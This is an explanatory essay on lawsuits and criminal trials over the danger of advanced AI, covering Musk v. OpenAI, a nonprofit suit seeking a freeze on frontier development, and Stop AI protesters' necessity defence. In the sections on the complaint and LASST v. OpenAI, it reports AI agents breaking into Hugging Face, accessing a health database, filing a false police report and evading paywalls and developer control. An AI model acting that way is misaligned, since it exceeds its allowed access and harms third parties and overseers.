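William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said that the decision was "a substantive one" and that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality". Musk is right at least that nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed a charitable trust.

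Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline to sue passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings. News coverage of the appeal seems to stop in May 2026, with no ruling reported since. Even if Musk won the appeal, a second trial would still be about what OpenAI owed its donors.

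### Did the court silence the issue?

The Midas Project, a civil society group that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, thinks the company applied a double standard. In 2023 Altman and Russell both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three years later, Altman's lawyers called Russell's warnings dystopian. The Decoder described their motion as an attempt to silence a safety expert.

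OpenAI's inconsistency doesn't make the numbers Russell borrowed reliable. But the more serious complaint behind the charge of hypocrisy is that jurors could not hear expert evidence about catastrophe. If OpenAI's charitable purpose was to prevent one, they were badly placed to judge how far the company had strayed from it.

TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* sides with the judge because the case was about the future of OpenAI, not whether AI should exist. The choice of parties supports this view, since Musk and OpenAI were both building advanced AI and neither had any reason to argue that nobody should. Each side had 24 hours to present its whole case on liability, and a serious inquiry into extinction could have taken all of that time. A win for Musk would have moved money and changed the management at one company, but his own company, xAI, would have carried on as before.

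On the whole, the judge was right to keep this case narrow, but she probably went too far by excluding the entire fourth opinion when only its numbers were borrowed. Even if that was a mistake, it almost certainly didn't change the verdict, because Russell's views on catastrophe had no bearing on when Musk learned about OpenAI's restructuring.

The rules also kept out some of OpenAI's best evidence. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware had decided not to object to the company's conversion, and jurors might well have taken that as official approval. Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that they had negotiated with the two offices, but not how the negotiations ended. The press releases announcing the result were hearsay. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so jurors would have heard only one side's account of a private negotiation, and Musk's lawyers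 would have had no official to cross-examine.

She applied the same reasoning to smaller items. She barred lawyers from using a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's removal in 2023 because its author was not a witness, but allowed testimony in which Helen Toner, a former board member, answered questions about an *Economist* article she had co-written. Her decisions on much of the disputed material depended on whether lawyers could question the person who wrote it.

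### What the public learned

The trial was more useful to outsiders than the verdict. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. Gonzalez Rogers also allowed jurors to ask written questions, which went into the record. The two sides submitted hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

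Much of the evidence concerned the character of people who may end up controlling very powerful AI. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told the court Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning his plan for AGI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive piece of evidence, and the judge remarked that the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

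The public could also read parts of Russell's deposition that the jury did not hear. In it, he suggested that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year. A risk of 1% a year would be a million times higher. He also recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had described a race that the companies could not pull out of. If Musk's lawyers had offered that remark to prove that such a race existed, OpenAI could have objected to it as hearsay.

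People could also listen to part of the trial. On 1 May the court changed its rules to let judges stream audio of civil jury trials, and Gonzalez Rogers was the first to do so. The stream began on 4 May, the day Russell testified, and about 470 people were listening that afternoon (Tubefilter, 2026). Musk's testimony was not streamed because he had testified the week before. The court's notice, *Musk v. Altman trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), prohibited recording or rebroadcasting the audio. The new rule does not allow video, or any streaming of criminal trials (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. District OKs Civil Court Audio Feeds Including Musk Trial*). Activists who hope to argue the danger of AI while on trial for criminal charges in a federal court will therefore have a smaller audience.

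OpenAI also used the power to compel evidence against its critics. It sent a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to the Midas Project, which was not a party to the case. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI wanted all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other campaign groups. Any organisation that goes to court to obtain a developer's files should expect the developer to demand its files too.

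### What a litigant could do differently

The choice of claim matters most. Musk's claims allowed the court to treat the danger of AI as background, and his lawyers had trouble connecting it to anything OpenAI had done. eWeek argued that Russell made the race to AGI sound dangerous without showing that the company had broken a specific commitment. A stronger case would start from a particular decision, such as training a more capable model after a failed safety test, and a legal duty that the decision violated. The court would then have to rule on the danger. The plaintiff should also sue promptly and, preferably, be someone who doesn't own an AI company.

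Experts should either defend their own estimates or do without numbers. Russell's deposition suggests a way to do the latter. He proposed a standard for acceptable risk and said that nothing he had heard from the companies' leaders gave reason to believe that AI came anywhere near meeting it. He could defend that argument under cross-examination without saying how likely extinction is. A judge might still find it irrelevant or too frightening, but could not dismiss it as someone else's opinion.

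Warnings made outside court are easiest to use as evidence when they come from the defendant. Under the federal rules, a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, so Altman's signature on the 2023 statement was easier to admit than Hinton's percentages, though it still had to be relevant. The other side's testimony may also create an opening. The order of 25 March allowed either side to ask for a new ruling if the other "opens the door". If OpenAI's witnesses had assured jurors that AI could never cause a catastrophe, Musk's lawyers could have asked to bring back Russell's fourth opinion.

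Finally, a litigant might do better without a jury. Judges worry much less about unfair prejudice when they decide a case alone, since they trust themselves not to reach a verdict out of fear. A suit that seeks only an injunction is usually tried without a jury, and an injunction is also the remedy that could stop a company from training its next model.

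## Suing to stop the development of more capable AI

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, to rule that building more capable AI is illegal. Nobody had asked for such a ruling in Musk's case. The nonprofits' suit, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, seeks an injunction and no money, so there will probably be no jurors whom talk of extinction might frighten.

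The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online child safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a jury in the spring that AI could kill everyone.

A day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they are served. They will probably start with a demurrer, which argues that a suit should fail even if every fact it alleges is true. The judge would then assume that AI might kill everyone and decide only whether the law gives these plaintiffs a remedy. If it doesn't, the case will end before any witness testifies about the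 danger.

### What the nonprofits want

California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny lists five that the complaint calls unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement of AI systems
2. developing AGI or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
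5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

AI self-improvement and superintelligence are unusual targets for a law about business practices, because a company can pursue them without selling anything. But a suit limited to products on sale would not cover unreleased systems, such as the prototype involved in July's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two court orders the nonprofits want. One would bar the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones. The companies could keep selling the models they already had.

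The plaintiffs' public message is milder. Sommer (2026) reposted what appears to be a note from Public Citizen to its supporters, in which the group calls for a pause on the most dangerous systems "until enforceable safety standards are in place". A judge might find that easier to grant than a freeze with no stated end.

### The companies' own warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens largely with the defendants' own words. After summarising their predictions of disaster, it adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The hearsay objection that helped keep estimates Stuart Russell had taken from others out of Musk's trial should not apply to these warnings.

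Some of these statements are better evidence than others. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would come along in the meantime. He seems to have been at least half joking. Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" dates from 2014, and it is an admission only against his own company, not Google or Meta. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction.

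The most useful passage may be in the registration statement for Anthropic's sale of shares, where the company wrote that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in these documents, so they have a reason to be accurate. But a judge would know that they also have a reason to list every conceivable risk.

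None of these statements is an admission that anyone has broken a law. Using them as evidence for an injunction may also lead lawyers to tell executives to say less about extinction, and the public would then lose one of its few sources of information about what the companies believe.

### Standing

A private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging, so the fact that superintelligence might kill everyone is not enough. California voters added this requirement in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses on behalf of clients who had lost nothing.

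Advocacy groups try to meet this rule by showing that they had to spend resources on the problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted this argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending had to serve the association's existing mission and could not be part of the cost of suing. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits similarly say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten.

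Whether this works will depend on what they spent the money on. If the Heat Initiative's staff dropped other projects to help families deal with an existing chatbot, that looks much like the doctors' case. But the companies could reply that a loss caused by an existing chatbot gives nobody standing to challenge the training of its successor. The Alliance for Secure AI can also hardly complain that AI distracted it from its work, because it exists to campaign about AI.

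Federal courts are stricter about standing, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. If the AI companies moved this case to federal court and the judge there found no standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

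State governments avoid most of this problem, since they can sue to protect the public. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a consumer protection statute much like California's.

### Finding a law that someone has already broken

A practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law. No California or federal statute forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits rely on public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers anything that harms the health of many people or interferes with their use of property. The usual example is a factory whose fumes spread over a town. In this case, the property includes computer systems that AI agents have broken into.

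Public nuisance law can apply broadly. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, largely because they had promoted it knowing that it was dangerous. Executives' warnings about AI could be used to show that their companies also knew of the danger. But the case concerned paint already on the walls, not a future product, and the plaintiffs were cities and counties. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, describes a Hawaii individual's suit against OpenAI for public nuisance, negligent design and failure to warn.

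Hacking is easier to match to a statute, since both California and US federal law ban unauthorised access to computers. But those laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and in the recent incidents nobody told the agents to hack anything. A company that keeps deploying similar agents after many such incidents will find it harder to say that it didn't know this could happen.

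The nonprofits also argue that the companies' practices are unfair. A practice can be unfair even if it violates no other law. California courts disagree about how to judge unfairness, but one test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. Under that test, a judge would have to compare the danger of more capable AI with its benefits, which is closer to the public debate than any other part of the case.

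The companies will probably point out that California's legislature has already considered the danger. The frontier AI law it passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't stop them from building anything. The nonprofits can answer that requiring developers to report accidents doesn't give them permission to cause accidents.

### Proving a harm that has not happened

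Plaintiffs can sue before a disaster happens, but they need evidence that the threat is real. The Unfair Competition Law applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, and courts can stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone.

The complaint starts with past incidents. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, it says that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. It also says that the companies were investigating thousands of other attacks and losses of control.

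The complaint tries to close the large gap between AIs dodging a paywall and AIs killing everyone by arguing that today's systems already break the law on their own, yet are "the least capable they will ever be". Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of AIs getting around safeguards credible but the existential claims speculative. He objects that the complaint equates not fully understanding a system with not controlling it, although people accept aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. His comparison also helps the nonprofits, because airliners and new drugs need a regulator's approval before sale.

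A suit over a past breach avoids much of this difficulty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit whose lawyer Tyler Whitmer also represents the plaintiffs in San Francisco, brought *LASST v. OpenAI* on 29 September 2026 over the July break-in. The break-in is not in serious dispute. OpenAI has acknowledged it, Hugging Face has published its findings, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research have investigated parts of it. It involved many agents, and according to the San Francisco complaint, OpenAI did not find out until days later.

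| | *LASST v. OpenAI* | *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at issue | A break-in that has happened | Past incidents and a possible future catastrophe |
| Companies sued | OpenAI | Five developers |
| Main question of fact | What went wrong, and who was responsible? | How dangerous would more capable systems be? |
| Bearing on superintelligence | Indirect | Direct |

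LASST was not the company the agents hacked, so it too has to show a loss of its own. Even winning completely in a case about one break-in would not settle whether OpenAI may build a superintelligence. But a win could establish that a developer is responsible for what its agents do without instructions, which later plaintiffs could use. The case might also uncover internal records of how the containment failed.

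Lawyers who spoke to the trade publication Law360 in September doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, judging by the headline, "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". The nonprofits filed such a suit two months later.

### Judges and policy

Even if the nonprofits have standing and a good legal theory, the judge may think elected politicians should decide. California courts sometimes refuse to hear claims under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court declined to work out how many hours of nursing care a chain of homes had to provide, which is a much easier question than how capable an AI should be allowed to be.

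But the nursing homes already had a regulator, and frontier developers have nothing comparable. The day LASST sued, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline and no penalties. Since nobody else is in charge, a court that refuses to decide is in practice letting training continue. A cautious judge might still want to wait for the new Congress, since Democrats promised tighter regulation before they won control of it in November.

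In September, AI users in Florida and California sued for the opposite reason, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports. Companies that want a slowdown but fear this kind of suit might quietly welcome an injunction halting development, because obeying a court order isn't conspiring with competitors.

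### The breadth of the order

An injunction must state clearly what it prohibits, because people who disobey it can face fines or jail. A ban on "more capable" AI is not clear enough. For example, it would leave unclear whether a developer could train a model that is better than its predecessor at translating Welsh but worse at writing software. A judge could define capability by particular tests, but developers might then build systems that do badly on those tests and well on everything else. A limit on computing power would be simpler to check, although better algorithms would let companies do more with the same amount of computing power.

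If the order imposed a strict freeze, it might also forbid some safety work, because making a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

The order would bind only the companies in the case. Chinese developers could continue, and so could any American company the nonprofits didn't sue. The defendants might also argue that a California statute doesn't govern what they do in other states or countries. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London.

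State governments have asked courts for conditional orders. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Eight other states sued the company in October to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). Such an order could amount to a freeze if nobody knows how to meet its condition.

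After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Claims Journal reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. The lawsuit may have prompted the pause without a ruling, but OpenAI's models had also been involved in several embarrassing incidents by then, which could explain it instead.

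### When people sued to stop a particle collider

People have sued before to stop a project they feared could destroy the Earth. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. They feared that it might make a tiny black hole that would fall into the Earth and slowly consume it. They also feared that it might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

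Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, replied that any such black hole should evaporate almost at once. Because nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate, they also argued that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Critics pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast enough to fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might stay. The physicists answered that very dense stars would trap even the fast ones, and that those stars have survived.

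The court never judged this argument. *Sancho v. Department of Energy* relied on a law that requires the US government to study the environmental effects of major federal projects. In September 2008, after the collider had been switched on, Judge Helen Gillmor found that it was not a major federal project because the United States had paid less than a tenth of its cost and didn't control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing and that an American environmental report would not have stopped a European laboratory.

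Germany's constitutional court also rejected a German woman's complaint the same year. The judges said she had to explain how the experiments might cause the damage she predicted, however great, even if it was the destruction of the Earth. Otherwise anyone could block any research project by predicting a large enough disaster.

Lawyers for the AI companies will surely cite these cases, but the resemblance is limited. CERN's scientists said their machine was safe, whereas the heads of several AI companies say their systems may not be. The collider's opponents could cite no incident, and cosmic rays provided a natural experiment that has no equivalent for superintelligence. A California court also has power over companies based in California, which the court in Hawaii did not have over CERN. The German court's demand for a plausible route from the experiment to the disaster is the part most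 applicable to AI. The nonprofits can offer such a route, though several of its steps are disputed.

### How a judge could assess the danger

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked how a judge should have handled the collider case if it had reached the scientific questions. A judge cannot learn particle physics in a few weeks, and nearly everyone who understands it well enough to testify has some connection to the field. Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety assessment instead of trying to redo it.

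A judge who knows no physics can still ask whether the theory behind the assessment has been stable. The case for the collider's safety had changed, since physicists first thought that such machines could not make black holes, then that they might but the holes would evaporate. The judge can also ask how often the scientists have made mistakes, who checks their work, whether people in the organisation would notice and report bad news, and whether the reviewers' careers depend on the project going ahead.

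The AI companies would do badly on several of these questions. Nobody has a settled theory of why large models behave as they do. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic was preparing to sell about $64 billion of shares in the week after the nonprofits sued, which gave it a strong financial reason to keep building. But the companies have also published warnings about their own products, which an organisation that suppresses bad news would be unlikely to do.

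A fair judge would ask the plaintiffs the same questions. Advocacy groups raise money by warning of danger, and predictions about when AI will become dangerous have changed a lot too. Johnson's method can show only that a safety assessment is unreliable, not how likely the disaster is, so a judge who has stopped trusting the companies still has to decide what to do.

### The arithmetic of an injunction

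A trial could take years, so anyone who wants to stop the next training run needs a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is going on. The judge has to decide before hearing all the evidence and may get it wrong. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the federal appeals court in Chicago put the problem as a formula. A judge should grant the order if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

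P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The left side is the expected harm from refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from granting it.

If a wrongly granted order would cause the defendant 100 units of harm, a plaintiff with an even chance of winning must face a harm (Hp) of more than 100 units. If the plaintiff's chance is only 1%, then 0.01 × Hp must exceed 0.99 × 100, or 99, so Hp must exceed 9,900.

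| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Harm the plaintiff must face if Hd is 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 100 |
| 10% | more than 900 |
| 1% | more than 9,900 |
| 0.1% | more than 99,900 |

In a commercial dispute like the one over hospital supplies that the Chicago court decided, one side's harm is rarely 99 times the other's, so weak claims fail. Extinction would be a far larger harm. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, the loss comes to $80 quadrillion. If a freeze would cost the companies $100 billion and the nonprofits had a 1% chance of winning, Hp, the harm from denying the freeze, would have to exceed 99 times the companies' cost, or $9.9 trillion. That is only about one eight-thousandth of the loss from extinction.

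P covers only the chance of winning the case, so Hp should include the chance that the disaster happens at all. Even so, on these figures the judge should freeze development if there is more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance that it would kill everyone before the trial ended. The lower of the annual risks that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to Russell is 1%, about eighty times that threshold. If the judge also counts people not yet born, almost any chance above zero is enough to justify a freeze.

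Applied strictly, the formula would have stopped the collider too, along with anything else that someone could argue has even a tiny chance of ending the world. The companies could also use the formula against a freeze, by arguing that it would delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people, or that a less careful rival would build superintelligence first and cause the extinction that the plaintiffs fear. With enormous possible harms on both sides, the result depends entirely on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

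California judges, including those in San Francisco, weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Neither they nor most federal courts use the formula. Under *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a judge may not grant the order, regardless of the balance of harms, unless the plaintiff has "some possibility" of winning, so even the threat of extinction can't justify an order if the claim has no basis in law.

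"Some possibility" is a low standard, though, and a judge facing an extinction claim would probably want more. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), federal courts require irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. A court that applied that rule literally would turn away a plaintiff who proved a 20% chance of extinction, which seems far too strict. Under a better rule, courts would require solid evidence for each step towards the disaster before considering its size, and would then count only the harm that the order could prevent. A freeze on five companies would prevent much less harm if their rivals took over the work.

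A judge could also place a much smaller burden on the companies by issuing a short order against AI systems that direct their own research, with a review date, instead of freezing everything more capable than the models of 12 November. The nonprofits would then need a smaller chance of winning, or a smaller chance of catastrophe, to justify the order.

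## Arguing the danger of AI as a defence in a criminal trial

People who sue an AI company have to show standing before a court will hear their case, but criminal defendants don't, because they have a right to answer the charge. Some opponents of superintelligence have therefore broken minor laws on purpose, hoping to explain to a jury why they did it.

Most of these defendants belong to Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. Its members began blocking OpenAI's entrances in autumn 2024, and they don't deny it. They rely on the necessity defence, the argument that a crime was justified because it was meant to prevent a greater harm. In a notice for an early court date, Stop AI said the greater harm was that "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". Three members later told KQED, a San Francisco public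 radio station, that they were going to court to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence.

### What a defendant has to prove

The textbook case of necessity is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants have to prove that:

1. they acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else
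2. they had no adequate legal alternative
3. they did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided
4. they believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have believed it too
5. they had not played a substantial part in causing the emergency

Prosecutors must still prove the crime itself beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant must prove necessity, but only has to show that each element is more likely true than not.

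Before the jury can consider a necessity defence, the judge decides whether the defendant has enough evidence on every element for a reasonable jury to accept it. If the evidence on any element falls short, the judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury and exclude most of the evidence about the greater harm as irrelevant.

### How well AI fits the test

The fifth element is the easiest for an AI protester to prove, since protesters have usually done nothing to build the technology. Sincerity is not hard to show either. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher in Stop AI, told reporters that she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and that she was willing to go to jail. The third element should also be manageable, because chaining a door creates far less danger than extinction would. Kaufmyn and others blocked OpenAI's headquarters on a Saturday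 in February 2025, when the offices were closed.

The closed offices make it harder to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary. Jurors might well accept that AI could kill everyone, since several heads of AI companies have said so, but they would also have to believe that locking an empty building for a few hours could help prevent it.

The emergency requirement is harder still to meet. The hiker will freeze tonight, whereas Kaufmyn was talking about years. Stop AI could reply that the important deadline is the last moment when anyone can stop the process, which may come long before anybody dies. It could also say that a danger need not be certain to be an emergency. If a crowded building had a one-in-five chance of collapsing this evening, few people would blame a stranger for breaking a window to get people out. Both points are fair, but a court would still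 ask why the protesters had to act that Saturday.

In *People v. Hsiung*, decided on 30 April 2026, a California appeals court held that the necessity defence requires an emergency that threatens physical harm. Wayne Hsiung, a founder of the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, had led activists onto two poultry farms. The court found that months of preparation undermined any claim to have faced such an emergency. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers. A group that plans a blockade with a chain and a padlock weakens its necessity defence in the same way.

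An AI protester's defence is most likely to fail on the requirement that the defendant had no legal alternative. Hsiung had not used a California law that lets private citizens report animal cruelty to the authorities. Opponents of AI have no equivalent law, but they can vote, lobby, publish and march. Courts tend to treat these options as adequate even when they have not worked. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states reasoned that petitioning Congress is always an adequate alternative, because Congress can change its mind. Prosecutors can now also cite the civil suits that nonprofits filed against AI developers in the autumn of 2026 as a legal alternative.

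*Hsiung* did leave protesters a narrower defence, mistake of law. Some crimes, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business, require a specific intent, and a sincere mistake about the law can negate it. Hsiung had legal opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor telling him that his plan was lawful. The court ruled that the jury should have been allowed to consider whether he honestly believed them, and it reversed two of his convictions. The same opinions had counted against his necessity defence as a sign of planning. An AI protester could also try arguing mistake of law, but the jury would then be deciding what the protester believed about trespass law, not whether superintelligence is dangerous.

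### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* gives the prosecution's account of a Stop AI protest at OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025. Members of the group put a chain through the front door handles, locked it and sat down in front. The police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

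Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. The maximum sentence was a year in jail.

The defence wanted Sam Altman as a witness, and in November 2025 a member of the team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre. A court quashed it the following month. On the morning Kaufmyn was due in court, she said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity and that they hoped to subpoena Altman again. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence and less if not, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

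The jury at Kaufmyn's trial heard from the AI expert Stuart Russell, who had also testified in Musk's case, where the federal judge stopped him from telling jurors that AI could become catastrophic. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. She was surprised, given Russell's testimony, and told reporters that the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans".

Mishaan said the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and she expected to serve seven. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service.

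### Did the jury consider necessity?

It is unclear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions such an instruction. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), whose title means "first in the world", says the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. That suggests jurors had to decide that question, but the article relies on other outlets' reporting and may be describing a guilty verdict loosely.

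Russell's appearance is a better clue, since an AI researcher could offer little evidence about who chained a door. It isn't proof, because a judge can hear an expert and still decide that the defence fails on another element, such as the legal alternatives. Russell's evidence could also have been relevant to Kaufmyn's intent. Anyone who needs to know can ask the court for the written jury instructions in case 25404422.

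The verdict wouldn't show what the jurors thought about AI in either case. If they did consider necessity, they may have agreed with everything Russell said and still decided that Kaufmyn could have protested from the sidewalk. Stop AI hoped that ordinary people would give their judgment on the threat of extinction, but jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts, so this was unlikely to happen even with the most generous judge.

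### What happened in climate trials

Climate activists have used the same defence for longer. The best-known American cases began on 11 October 2016, when five activists tried to shut down the pipelines that carry oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States by closing their emergency valves, then waited for the police. *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists Puts the Political System Itself* (Stephenson, 2018) describes the letter they sent to President Obama that morning, in which they argued that no plausible legal way remained to end tar-sands extraction fast enough.

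The protesters acted in four states, so several judges ruled on much the same conduct and disagreed. The table also includes two other climate protests from the same period.

| Protest | Ruling on necessity | Did jurors hear climate experts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil train, Washington (tried 2016) | Judge heard the evidence, then barred the defence | Yes | Guilty of trespass, not guilty of obstructing the train |
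| Pipeline valve, Washington (2017) | Barred | No | Guilty of burglary; an appeals court reversed in 2019 because the jury should have considered necessity |
| Pipeline valve, North Dakota (2017) | Barred | No | Guilty; the man who closed the valve went to prison |
| Pipeline valves, Minnesota (2018) | Allowed | No | Acquitted before the defence presented its case |
| Gas pipeline, Boston (2018) | Accepted by the judge | No jury | Not responsible |

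The Minnesota defendants came closest to the trial they wanted. Judge Robert Tiffany allowed the defence, prosecutors appealed and lost, and the climate scientist James Hansen was ready to testify. But after the prosecution finished its case, Tiffany acquitted the activists because the state had not shown that they damaged the pipeline, so the jury never heard Hansen.

Similarly, prosecutors in Boston reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions shortly before the trial, which took the case away from a jury. The judge let the protesters explain themselves briefly and found them not responsible by reason of necessity. A prosecutor who doesn't want a public hearing on climate change, or on AI, can often avoid one by reducing the charges or not bringing any.

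The Washington train case is the most similar to Kaufmyn's. Jurors heard experts on climate and rail safety, and the judge praised the defendants. But he then told the jury not to consider the necessity defence, because the defendants had not shown that they lacked legal alternatives.

Hansen had more success in England in 2008, when he testified for six Greenpeace activists who had climbed a power station's chimney and painted on it. They used a different defence, arguing that they had a lawful excuse because they were protecting property from climate change, and the jury acquitted them. English judges have since become much less willing to let juries consider such defences, but some jurors remain sympathetic. When a judge withdrew necessity and two other defences from four people accused of damaging a factory over the war in Gaza, the jury still failed to reach a verdict, according to Garden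 Court Chambers' *Jurors refuse to convict four Palestine Action defendants*. In another case, a High Court judge refused to let a woman be tried for contempt over a sign telling jurors that they could acquit according to their conscience, according to ABC News' *British climate protester won't be charged for sign*.

American jurors can also acquit someone who is plainly guilty, and nobody can punish them for it. But judges don't normally tell them this, and a California judge may remove a juror who refuses to apply the law. A protester who loses the argument over necessity might still be acquitted by a sympathetic jury, but can't openly ask jurors to disregard the law.

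### Should a jury excuse lawbreaking for a cause?

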